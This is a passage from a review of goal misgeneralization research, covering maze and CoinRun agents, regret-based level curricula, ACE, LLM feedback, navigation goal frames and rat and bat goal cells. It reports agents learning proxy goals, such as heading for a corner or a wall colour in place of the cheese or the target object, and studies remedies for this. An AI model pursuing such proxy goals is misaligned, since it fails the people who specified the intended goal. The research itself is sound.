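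ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", also edits the levels the agent has just trained on. It makes 12 small random changes to each, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the result if the agent's regret on it is high. In the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so they could turn one maze with misplaced cheese into many similar ones but could not create the first such maze.

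Estimating regret requires knowing the best possible score on a level. In the mazes, the program can calculate this exactly by finding the shortest path. If the cheese is *d* steps away, the best score is 0.999^(*d*−1). Most tasks don't allow such a calculation, so the researchers also tried a sampled estimate based on the highest score the agent has achieved on that level.

The sampled estimate can differ greatly from the exact regret because it depends on whether the agent has happened to reach the cheese. Suppose the cheese is 21 steps away and the agent always goes to the corner. The exact regret is 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. The sampled estimate is zero until the agent first reaches the cheese in that maze. If it does so once, in 30 steps, its best score becomes about 0.97, and the estimate rises to nearly that value once the agent goes back to ignoring the cheese.

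### Results in the corner and dish games

Agents trained with domain randomisation needed the shares of distinguishing levels given earlier, about 10% in the corner game and 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable, remaining robust in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. Prioritised replay with the sampled estimate was the least reliable regret-based method overall.

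As the theory predicts, the adversary usually picked distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix. The regret-based runs took about twice as long, because the agent played many levels without learning from them. The extra time doesn't explain their advantage, since in the dish game most regret-based methods did better after 200 million training steps than domain randomisation did after 1.5 billion.

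If the original mix contains no distinguishing levels, replaying or copying levels cannot help. ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralization when the researchers let its edits move the cheese. However, a designer who thinks of moving the cheese could also move it in the original levels. ACCEL is more useful when its edits vary many features of a level and the designer doesn't know which of them matters.

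### Places and markers

This tenfold difference suggests that a place is a more persistent proxy than a marker. But only the dish ends the level, so following the dish is the more serious mistake and probably the easier one to train away.

For example, suppose the cheese is 21 steps away by the shortest path and 41 steps away via the corner. An agent that visits the corner first can still score 0.999⁴⁰, or about 0.96, instead of 0.98. It loses about 0.02, while an agent that goes to the dish first loses the whole 0.98, about fifty times as much. The agents in the corner game often failed to go on to the cheese, so they lost more than this. Ending the level when the mouse reaches the corner would make the comparison fairer.

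Neither game tests whether places are harder to unlearn once an agent has learned to seek them, because the agents trained on the same mix of levels from the start. If an attraction to places survives retraining, as the attraction to colours and shapes did in Brown and Young's agents, removing a location proxy from a trained agent could take more distinguishing levels than preventing it from forming.

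### Blind spots

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test with 122 cheese positions, agents trained with the more advanced methods generally succeeded at more positions, but some still failed at certain ones. An agent that fails at 6 of the 122 positions loses only about 5% of its average score, but its worst-case regret is close to 1, so the guarantee in the second theorem does not apply to it. The maps show only one agent per method, so it is unclear whether agents trained with other random seeds would fail at the same positions.

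The researchers also limited the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a square region around the corner, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere. Agents trained with domain randomisation scored low for every size of region. The regret-based methods again used the distinguishing levels more often, and in some cases their agents learned to follow the cheese beyond the region.

Agents learned to follow the object more easily in CoinRun than in the maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere. One reason may be that the coin's position varied in all the training levels, not just a small share. Another may be that the camera follows the agent, so a coin near the end of a level can appear at the same pixels as a coin in the middle. In the maze, cheese outside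 the training region appears at pixels where the network has rarely or never seen cheese. Training a maze agent with a camera that follows the mouse, while still restricting the cheese to the training region, would show how much the camera matters.

### Keys and chests

The regret-based methods performed worst on a version of Keys and Chests, the game in which agents collect more keys than they need. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse here than domain randomisation.

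The sampled estimate failed because an agent rarely gets a high score by chance when there are only three chests. The agent's best score on a distinguishing level stayed low, so the estimated regret was low too, and the adversary favoured other levels. ACCEL made this worse by copying levels, which filled the store with more non-distinguishing ones.

ACCEL did well in this game when it used exact regret. But to calculate the best score for each level, the program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. That is practical in a maze of 13 by 13 squares, but a designer could rarely do an equivalent calculation for a realistic task. How useful these methods are therefore depends on finding better ways to estimate what an agent could have achieved.

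### Learning from levels without rewards

Sometimes a designer can show the agent new situations but can't score its behaviour in them. ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"), which Armstrong and colleagues tested on CoinRun, uses such situations to work out which goals are consistent with the training rewards.

The agent first trains with the coin at the end of each level. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and constructs two reward functions that fit the training data, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

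A person then sees a high-scoring image for each function and picks the correct one. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with misplaced coins, using the chosen function in place of the game's reward. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" version, which skips the human choice and maximises the average of the two functions.

The last column of the table applies the simple model used earlier for the standard agent. In that model, an agent either goes for the coin and gets it or does as well as the random baseline.

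| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Estimated rate of coin-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 8% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% | 36% |

For ACE after the human choice, the calculation is (0.7170 − 0.5550) / 0.4450 = 0.364. This result may be too low, because an agent that goes for the coin and dies on the way counts as not seeking it. The change in behaviour is real, since the ACE agent turned back from the end wall for a missed coin, as described earlier.

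The title *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* overstates the result, since the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare their agent with one trained on real rewards for misplaced coins, so it is unclear how many of those misses any method could avoid. ACE is also proprietary, and they do not explain how it constructs the two functions. This is the most important step, because a person can choose the right goal only if it is among the options.

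Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, in place of a person. They trained maze agents with the cheese in a region at the top right, paused training two thirds of the way through, and gave the model examples of the agents' behaviour. In 80% of queries, the model identified that nothing in the training mazes distinguished the cheese from its location.

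The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had the model compare 1,800 pairs of runs. They trained a reward function on these comparisons and used it for the last third of the agent's training, in the original mazes. This improved scores on test mazes for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest improvement at size 4. The researchers describe training one agent with each method, so random variation between training runs may explain some of the differences.

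Training with the cheese always in the exact corner produced no improvement. This is to be expected, because in those mazes even a reward function that values cheese correctly rewards an agent for going to the corner. A better reward helps only if the agent also trains on levels where the two goals differ.

### Instructions and expert help

Giulio Starace's 2023 master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, explores giving agents a description of the task in words. An instruction such as "reach the cheese" contains information that the reward does not. But if the agent gets the same instruction in every training maze and the cheese is always in the corner, it can ignore the words without losing reward. The robot model in *Editing the Goal* often succeeded without an instruction in one set of tasks. Language probably helps only if training includes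 similar scenes with different instructions, so that an agent that ignores the words gets less reward.

Another approach is to let an agent that may have the wrong goal hand control to an expert. Trinh and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent collected more coins whenever it could ask for help. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent's action probabilities showed uncertainty, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged unusual images. This is probably because random requests often came before the agent had passed the coin, rather than at the end wall. The help doesn't change the agent's goal, so the agent may run to the right again as soon as the expert hands back control.

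*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods across 19 environments for deciding when to hand control to an expert. The agents had no access to the expert or the test levels while learning when to do so. No method was consistently the best, and all performed well below a policy trained with the expert on the test levels.

### Changing what the agent sees

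Changing the picture so that no fixed patch of pixels stays useful could stop an agent from tying its behaviour to one. An agent-centred view does this by keeping the agent in the middle. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, found that such a view raised test accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60 in a grid world where agents had to put objects on a bed. They tested agents on new combinations of objects and instructions, but did not separate an object from its usual place.

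In the maze, an agent-centred view would remove the corner's fixed position on the screen. But if the cheese were always at the top right, it would still be above and to the right of the mouse in nearly every training maze, so the view would make a location proxy harder to learn, but not a directional one. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues centred the image on the agent from the beginning, and the actor still learned to go right.

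In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in a simple game without walls. The character starts in the centre and has to get a key and reach a door. The key and door were always to its left in training, but to its right in the test levels. Every type of agent won essentially all the training levels.

| View | Test levels won |
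|---|---|
| Whole level, fixed | 0.0% |
| Centred on the character | 3.8% |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9% |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0% |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9% |
| Rotated only | 70.5% |

Centring alone barely helped, because "go left" worked in every training level whether or not the picture was centred. Rotation made the biggest difference. Ye and colleagues turned the picture so that the character always faced up, turned the controls with it, and started the character facing a random direction. One direction on the map could then be any of several directions on the screen, so no single button led to the key.

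Even rotating the input failed at first, because the agents could work out their heading from the rotated pixels of the character's image and kept going left. Rotation helped only after the researchers replaced the character with a plain square. Changing the frame of the input therefore removes a directional proxy only if nothing else in the picture reveals the old direction.

Rotation does not work in every game either. In a space-shooting game, it reduced test wins from 49.0% to 1.5% when used on its own. It also requires a character that faces in some direction.

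Random shifts, which move the whole picture by a different amount each time, have similar limits. They would stop a maze agent from relying on fixed pixels, but the walls would move with the cheese, so the agent could still seek the same corner of the maze or go up and right. Randomly rotating the whole maze while keeping the controls fixed would make "up and right" unreliable, since the cheese would appear in different corners of the screen. The agent would then have to work out which corner to go to, and the cheese would be an obvious cue.

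CoinRun's character needs gravity to pull it down the screen, so mirroring the levels is a more natural change in that game. If half the training levels ran from right to left, an agent that always went right would fail in those. But the coin would still be next to the end wall in every level, so an agent that ran away from its starting point until it reached a wall would earn full reward. To separate the coin from the wall, the designer has to change their relative positions.

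## How goals are specified for robots and simulated navigators

The maze and CoinRun agents had to learn what to reach from rewards alone. Robots and simulated navigators usually receive a goal as part of their input, and the goal changes from run to run. An agent that always went to one place would fail most of its training runs, so training is unlikely to produce a fixed location proxy. The designer also chooses the reference frame for the input goal, but the network may convert the goal to another frame.

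### Points, objects and pictures

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, defined tasks that researchers still use. In point-goal navigation, the agent gets coordinates in metres relative to its starting point, such as (100, 300). In object-goal navigation, it gets a category, such as "refrigerator", and must find an object of that kind. Anderson and colleagues treated a picture as another way to specify a goal, but image-goal navigation has since become a separate task. Neither a category nor a photograph gives the goal's position, though the photograph shows the view from it.

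In a typical test, the agent moves through a scanned house it has never seen, stepping forward 0.25 metres or turning by a fixed angle. Anderson and colleagues recommended requiring the agent to signal its arrival, because an agent that passes the goal may not have recognised it. The episode counts as a success if the agent is close enough to the goal when it signals. A similar rule in CoinRun would have excluded most of the coins that agents collected by accident.

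The success rate ignores detours, so Anderson and colleagues also proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ × *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of episodes, *S*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest path and *p*ᵢ is the length of the agent's path. Suppose the shortest path is 8 metres in each of four episodes. The agent succeeds with paths of 8, 10 and 16 metres, then stops in the wrong room in the fourth episode. Its success rate is 75%, and its SPL is

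(1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.575.

*StopWatch* (2026) points out that the shortest path is an unfair standard when the agent has to search for the goal. It also reports a version of the score that compares the agent's path with that of an expert program exploring the same house. If the program's path were 14 metres long, the agent's 16-metre path would score 0.875 instead of 0.5.

### From coordinates to a distance and an angle

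Point-goal coordinates usually start out relative to the agent's starting position and heading. This frame is allocentric, because it stays put when the agent moves, although each episode has a new origin. Simulators often provide an ideal sensor, called GPS+Compass, that reports the agent's position (*x*, *y*) and heading *θ* in the same frame. If the target is at (*x*g, *y*g), the program can convert it to egocentric form at every step, using the same subtraction and rotation as in the first worked example:

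d*x* = *x*g − *x* and d*y* = *y*g − *y*

distance = √(d*x*² + d*y*²)

angle = atan2(d*y*, d*x*) − *θ*

The function atan2 gives the direction of the point (d*x*, d*y*), measured anticlockwise from the *x* axis. In this example, the *x* axis points the way the agent first faced, the *y* axis points to its left, and the target is at (6, 3). After the agent has moved to (2, 0) and turned 90 degrees left, the target's position minus the agent's is (4, 3). The target is 5 metres away at an angle of 36.9° − 90° = −53.1°, or about 53 degrees to the right. If the agent steps forward 0.25 metres, the distance becomes 4.85 metres and the angle becomes −55.5°, although the target has not moved.

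In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that received the target in this relative form, along with images from a depth camera. After 2.5 billion steps of training, their best agent largely solved the idealised task, reaching 98.0% of targets in unseen test houses with an SPL of 0.948.

They suspected that the agent exploited regularities in the layout of real homes and offices, so they trained an agent without a camera, which could rely only on its position and on typical layouts. It managed short routes, but when the target was 20 to 25 metres away its SPL was only about 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with a camera. Typical layouts therefore explain some of the success on short routes but little on long ones.

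### Estimating position from the camera

A real robot indoors has no such sensor. It can instead estimate its motion by comparing successive camera images, which is called visual odometry. If *g* is the target's position relative to the agent, and the agent has moved by (Δ*x*, Δ*y*) and turned by Δ*θ*, the new relative position is

*g*(new) = *R*(−Δ*θ*) × [*g*(old) − (Δ*x*, Δ*y*)],

where *R*(−Δ*θ*) rotates the result to match the new heading. Only the first value of *g* is exact. Every later value inherits the errors of the earlier ones, and errors in heading are especially harmful. If a robot misjudges its heading by 13 degrees and then drives 10 metres straight ahead, it ends up about 2.3 metres from its estimated position.

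In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report that agents' success rate fell from 99.6% in the idealised task to 0.3% without the position sensor and with realistic noise in the camera and motors. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) kept the noise but restored the sensor. Their agent reached 99.8% of targets, so nearly all of the drop came from the missing position. They also raised the best success rate on a public benchmark from 71% to 94% by using better visual odometry in place of the sensor.

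Agents still succeed less often when they have to estimate their own position and heading. In *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that knew their true position and heading succeeded in every episode with a single target, while agents that had to estimate them succeeded in 92.7%. Some of these successes were accidental, because the agent had stalled and declared the target found while it happened to be close enough. Excluding these accidental successes, the rates were 96.9% and 85.4%.

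Researchers now mostly use point-goal navigation as a component of larger systems or as a test for real robots. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) trained a policy on recordings of people steering robots remotely. The recordings did not include each person's intended destination, so the researchers used a later point on the robot's route as the goal. They gave the policy that point's distance and direction from the robot, the same format as in DD-PPO. Success rates are hard to compare across papers, partly because papers set different distance limits for success. *NavOL* (2026), which uses DD-PPO as a baseline, counts stopping within 1 metre of the goal as a success, whereas the original limit was 0.2 metres.

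### What blind agents remember

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) kept the ideal position sensor but removed the camera. Their agents received the target's coordinates and their own position and heading, all relative to the start. They also received their previous action and, within half a metre of the target, a signal of how close it was. They could detect a wall only by failing to move. The program did not convert the target's coordinates into a distance and an angle, so the network had to do any conversion itself.

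The network was an LSTM, which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next as a memory. After training in 483 scanned buildings, the agents reached 95.1% of targets in 18 new ones, with an SPL of 0.629. A simple algorithm that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits had an SPL of 0.46, even when the researchers gave it the better direction to turn at each wall. When they limited the agents' memory to a single step, success fell to almost zero. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

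The researchers then trained decoders to test what the memory contained. A linear classifier identified with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. Another decoder produced a floor plan of the area near the agent's route. They scored the plans by intersection over union, which is the area common to the predicted and true plans divided by the area covered by either. The average was 32.5% for the trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same routes. Other decoders recovered the agent's past positions less accurately on detours that looped back on themselves, so the memory seems to keep mainly what is useful for reaching the target.

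To test whether an agent could use this information, Wijmans and colleagues copied the final memory into a second blind agent, trained to start with such a memory, and sent it over the same route. Its SPL was 0.850. Comparing this with the first agent's 0.629 exaggerates the benefit, because second agents with an empty memory scored only 0.13 lower than those with the copied one, and because the researchers left out routes that the first agent failed to complete. The gain of 0.13 is still substantial, and the second agents took shortcuts through places the first had never visited.

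The copied memory was equally useful for going from the start to the target and for going back. This suggests the memory is not tied to the agent's final position. However, the second agents could have learned to convert an egocentric memory, since they received their new position as input.

The evidence for maps is weaker in agents that can see. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera, the trained network scored 40.1% on intersection over union and the untrained one 42.9%, although the trained network scored higher on another accuracy measure. An agent with a camera may not need to remember walls that it can see again.

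In another experiment, the researchers trained blind agents in a single house and gave all positions in that house's fixed coordinates. These agents memorised the building, so they took nearly the shortest possible paths there but never succeeded in a new house. The researchers changed both the coordinates and the number of houses, so the experiment does not show that fixed coordinates alone caused the memorisation. Training one agent in many houses with fixed coordinates, and another in a single house with coordinates relative to its starting point, would separate the two causes.

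### The object or its usual surroundings

In object-goal navigation, the agent usually still receives its position relative to its start, as *Stubborn* (2022) describes, but has to find out where the object is. It succeeds if it stops within 1 metre of any object in the target category. Because houses and starting points vary, a refrigerator's location can be predicted from the type of room but not from fixed coordinates.

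An agent searching for a refrigerator can sensibly look in the kitchen first. The kitchen becomes a proxy goal only if the agent prefers the kitchen to a refrigerator elsewhere, or stops in a kitchen that has no refrigerator.

Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, tested for a related shortcut by giving each room type its own wall colour. In the 20 training houses, kitchens had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue. Each house contained one each of nine target objects, always in its usual type of room. The test houses had new layouts, so the agent could not rely on memorised positions, and only the wall colours differed between test conditions.

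The agent's success rate fell by 69% after the colour changes, but it might have done worse simply because a blue kitchen was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore distinguished deceptive changes, in which the old colour of the target's room appeared in another room, from changes in which it disappeared from the house. An agent that searches for red walls should do worse when the bedroom is red than when no room is. They concluded that the agent was looking for the wall colour of the target's room.

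Their remedy, which resembles a steering vector, was to encode descriptions such as "blue wall" and "red wall" with a model trained on both images and text, and to add the differences between the encodings to the agent's image features during training. This made wall colour an unreliable cue, and success fell by only 23%. As in the maze, however, the designer has to know which cue to vary.

This experiment separates an object from the colour of its room, but not from the room itself. Putting the refrigerator in the bedroom would be closer to moving the cheese. Removing the refrigerator would also be informative, because an agent that signals arrival in an otherwise ordinary kitchen must be relying on the rest of the room.

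Many newer systems use language models to suggest where to look. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) notes that these suggestions link an object to a type of room or to other objects, but do not give likely positions within a room. The paper tests whether language models contain information about such positions by comparing the probabilities they assign to a description of a real room and to a copy in which two objects have swapped places. "Beside the bed" is a position in a frame attached to the bed, so a system that relies on it will look in the wrong place if someone moves the bed but not the object.

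### Matching a view or finding the thing in it

An image goal can specify either a position or an object. In the original task, the agent has to reach the random position in the house where a photograph was taken. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) objects that such a photograph may show nothing distinctive, and that a user is more likely to want a particular object, such as their own desk. It proposes a task in which the picture focuses on one object and may come from a different kind of camera. *Instance-aware Exploration-Verification-Exploitation for Instance ImageGoal Navigation* (2024) explains that this second task requires recognising the object from other viewpoints, while the first requires making the current view match the picture.

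If someone moves the pictured chair to another room, an agent that matches viewpoints should go to the chair's old surroundings, while one that finds objects should go to the chair. If the chair stays put, a success threshold of 1 metre may not distinguish the two agents. *AnyImageNav* (2026) measures viewpoint matching more strictly by estimating the position and heading of the camera that took the photograph, then reporting the robot's error in each.

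To reach a viewpoint, an agent has to work out the viewpoint's direction from two images. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) tests whether agents can learn this from navigation rewards alone. Agents using a small convolutional network that received both images stacked together succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when the simulator let them slide along walls after a collision. Those trained in a simulator where collisions stopped them, as they would stop a real robot, succeeded in only 31.7%. When the vision network had already learned to estimate relative positions from pairs of images, the success rates were 90.5% with sliding and 81.7% without.

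Even when tested without sliding, the small network did better if it had trained with sliding (54.6%) than if it had trained without it. Monaci and colleagues suggest that agents rarely see the goal if they keep getting stuck, so they get little practice at comparing it with their current view.

They then froze the vision networks and trained probes to estimate the goal's position and orientation relative to the agent. For the small network, the estimate was within 2 metres and 20 degrees in 41.6% of cases after training with sliding and 31.9% after training without it. Networks that supported better estimates also tended to navigate better. This correlation suggests that the agents use an egocentric estimate of the goal's position, but the researchers did not edit the estimate to see whether the agent changed course.

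An agent can also reach an image goal without being given the goal's direction. *VLD* (2025) trained a network to estimate the distance to a goal image and gave the estimate to a navigation policy. The policy periodically turned the robot in a full circle, which revealed the goal's direction by letting it compare estimates from different headings. It succeeded in 22 of 25 real-world trials.

Image-goal navigation has recently extended to flight. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) trained a policy that flies a drone to the viewpoint of a photograph in unseen surroundings, without a map, goal coordinates or a separate position estimator. The correct action depends on the drone's velocity as well as its position relative to the goal, and a single image does not show velocity.

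### General-purpose models as navigators

By late 2026, general-purpose models could search for objects about as well as a person. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models images from a forward-facing camera and a few simple actions, such as moving forward and turning, but no position, depth or map data. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the models and one human tester on 100 episodes from each of two sets of scanned buildings, HM3D v2 and MP3D. The stricter of the two success measures requires the agent to stop within 1 metre of an approved viewpoint. The other also accepts stopping with the target in sight.

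| Navigator | HM3D v2, within 1 metre | HM3D v2, target in sight accepted | MP3D, within 1 metre | MP3D, target in sight accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 89 | 93 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 95 | 66 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88 | 92 | 69 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65 | 83 | 46 | 74 |

Differences of a few points mean little with 100 episodes, and Zhou and colleagues could not check whether the models' developers had trained them on these benchmarks. The best results they list for a model trained specifically for navigation are 83.0% on HM3D v2 and 58.9% on MP3D, but those figures come from the full validation sets. *HoloNav-0* (2026), a more recent specialist system, reached 55.3% on MP3D with an SPL of 28.3%. Its low SPL may partly reflect the distance it travels while searching. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) attributes its model's long paths to training routes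 that encouraged thorough room-by-room searching, which finds more objects but takes longer.

Zhou and colleagues used a model to review 63 object-search failures by Opus 5.5. The target was visible in 39 of them, and the agent had chosen the wrong object in only five. Many of the remaining failures therefore involve where the agent has to stand rather than what it is looking for. The review does not test for layout shortcuts, because the objects were in their ordinary places.

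The researchers also gave some models tools that estimated the model's position and built a map, and tested them on a different task, following a written description of a route. The tools raised Opus 5.5's success rate from 82.3% to 82.7% when it otherwise used simple movements, and from 85.7% to 88.0% when it could also choose from suggested places to go. An explicit map frame therefore modestly helped a model that already navigated well without one.

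Estimating self-motion was still a problem on a real four-legged robot. The software reported the movement the model had commanded, not the robot's actual movement. When the robot turned less than commanded, the model could continue in the wrong direction. The model also had trouble keeping track of similar objects seen from different places.

### What the input frame leaves open

Varying the goal from run to run rules out many fixed proxies, but an agent given a category label can still learn to rely on a cue such as wall colour. Varying the goal also does not determine how the network represents it, because an agent that knows its own position and heading can convert start-relative coordinates into a distance and an angle, and back, without losing information.

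When a navigation system is made of separate modules, the information passed between them shows which reference frame the goal is in. *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (2023) first recognises the pictured object, then estimates its position relative to the robot and passes a distance and an angle to a movement policy. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) similarly uses stored images to find an object's position, which it passes to a DD-PPO policy. In both systems, the policy then heads for a place, so if someone moves the object, the robot may go to its old position, much like an agent with a location proxy. *Memory Over Maps* checks the depth camera before it lets the robot stop, which reduces the risk of stopping at an empty spot but does not reveal the object's new position.

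Testing which frame a single trained network uses requires examining its internal representations. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) trains separate linear decoders to recover positions from an agent's memory in allocentric and egocentric coordinates, and compares their errors. The decoders are linear because a nonlinear one, like the one that produced the blind agents' floor plans, could convert between the frames itself. The comparison shows which form is easier to decode. Finding out which one the agent uses would require editing each form separately and seeing which edit changes the agent's course.

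## How animal brains encode the direction and distance of a goal

Psychologists tested whether rats learn places or movements long before anyone ran similar tests on artificial agents. They often used a cross maze, which has four arms that meet at right angles. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm and turns right at the centre to reach food in the east arm. It could be learning where the food is or learning to turn right. To find out which, an experimenter starts the rat from the north arm. A rat that has learned the place now turns left into the east arm, while a rat that has learned the turn goes right, into the west arm. Moving an artificial agent's starting position distinguishes a learned place from a memorised route in the same way.

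### The same place or the same turn

In *Studies in Spatial Learning II*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) compared how quickly rats learn to go to a fixed place and to turn in a fixed direction. They trained two groups of eight rats, starting each rat from one arm of the maze on some trials and from the opposite arm on others. For one group the food was always in the same place, so the correct turn depended on the start. For the other group the food was always to the right. All eight rats in the place group learned within eight trials. None in the turning group learned as quickly, and five still hadn't succeeded after 72 trials.

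Only one rule worked for each group, so this experiment shows which rule is easier to learn. Packard and McGaugh (1996) tested which rule rats follow when both work in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine*. During training, their rats always started from the same arm and found food in the same place. On days 8 and 16, the researchers tested the rats by starting them from the opposite arm. Just before each test, they injected either the hippocampus, which is important for remembering places, or the caudate nucleus, which is important for habits. The injection was either salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly silences brain tissue.

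| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Same place | Same turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Same turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Same place | Same place |

The table gives each group's overall tendency. Rats given salt water went to the old place on day 8 but, after more training, repeated the old turn on day 16. When the caudate nucleus was silenced on day 16, rats went to the old place again. The habit of turning had come to override their knowledge of where the food was, without erasing it. A behavioural test shows which learned rule controls an animal's behaviour at the time, but the animal may know others. Similarly, the maze network's cheese channels still mark the cheese when the mouse goes to the corner.

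In both experiments, going to the same place also meant going in the same compass direction. An experimenter could separate the two by sliding the maze east until its west arm ends where its east arm used to end. A rat that seeks the old place should then enter the west arm, while a rat that has learned to go east should enter the east arm.

### Cells tuned to the direction of a goal

The best-known cells in the hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Together they represent the animal's own position in an allocentric frame. This does not explain how the brain represents a position the animal wants to reach.

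In *Vectorial Representation of Spatial Goals in the Hippocampus of Bats*, Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017) recorded from the hippocampus of flying bats. Some cells fired most when the goal was at a particular angle to the bat's direction of flight, which is an egocentric code. Others were tuned to the goal's distance, and many of these were also tuned to its direction, which together with distance specifies where the goal is relative to the bat. Many cells kept their tuning to direction when the bats could not see the goal, so the signal must have come at least partly from memory. According to *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* (2026), the activity faded within 10 to 15 minutes after the goal moved.

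An animal usually heads for its goal when it can, so a cell that responds to the goal's direction can be hard to tell from one that responds to the animal's own movement. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022) reduced this problem in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* by using a "honeycomb" maze of 61 hexagonal platforms. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rise, then steps onto one of them. Often neither leads straight to the goal. While waiting, the rat looks in every direction, so the researchers can measure how a cell responds when the rat faces away from the goal.

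Of 456 place cells recorded in five rats, 142 fired at rates that depended on the angle between the rat's head and a fixed point, called a convergence sink. For example, a cell might fire most when its sink is straight ahead. If an arrow on each platform shows the direction the rat faced when this cell fired most, the arrows all point towards the sink, whereas they would be parallel for a cell tuned to a compass direction. All 142 cells were tuned more strongly to their sinks than to any compass direction.

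The researchers found each sink by trying nearly 1,000 points and keeping the one that fitted best. Because such a search can find a good fit by chance, they repeated the whole search on 1,000 shuffled versions of the rat's head directions and accepted a cell only if its real fit beat 95% of the shuffled fits.

The sinks lay all over the maze and beyond its edge, mostly away from the goal, although in four of the five rats they were densest around it. When the researchers combined the cells' preferred directions, the resulting arrows converged close to the goal, so the cells indicate the goal as a group even though many individual cells point elsewhere.

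The researchers then moved the goal, and four of the rats learned its new position within a session. The centre of the sinks shifted from the old goal to the new one, mainly because different cells acquired sinks. Only 28 cells had a sink both before and after the change, and 64% of those sinks moved towards the new goal. The places where the cells fired moved only slightly, so the same cells can keep a fairly stable code for the rat's position while their directional tuning adapts to a new goal.

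These cells are hard to assign to a single reference frame. Ormond and O'Keefe tested whether each cell's firing depended on the sink's direction relative to the rat's head, its compass direction from the rat, or its distance. In 81 of the 142 cells, firing depended on distance and at least one of the directions, which is enough information to locate the sink.

When the rats searched the maze for scattered food instead, only 51 of 394 place cells had sinks, and these did not cluster around the goal from the other task. The clustering therefore seems to depend on having a goal, though Ormond and O'Keefe note that the maze was also structured differently during foraging, with all its platforms raised.

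### The goal or the route

A cell that seems to encode a goal may instead encode the route to it. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* (2021) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which rats chose between the two arms of a T-shaped maze. About 15% of the cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, reflected the rat's choice of goal and its outcome. But a rat that always starts from the stem of the T turns left for one goal and right for the other, so its choice of goal can't be separated from its choice of turn.

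In the honeycomb maze, the direction of the goal can differ from the direction of the animal's next movement. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the recordings from Ormond and O'Keefe's five rats to examine how activity changes within a fraction of a second. The hippocampus has a rhythm of 6 to 12 cycles per second, called theta. Within a cycle, place cells often fire in sequence, from cells for positions at or behind the animal to cells for positions farther ahead. If these "sweeps" preview the animal's next steps, they should point in the direction it is moving, but if they represent the goal, they should point to the goal whichever way the animal is moving.

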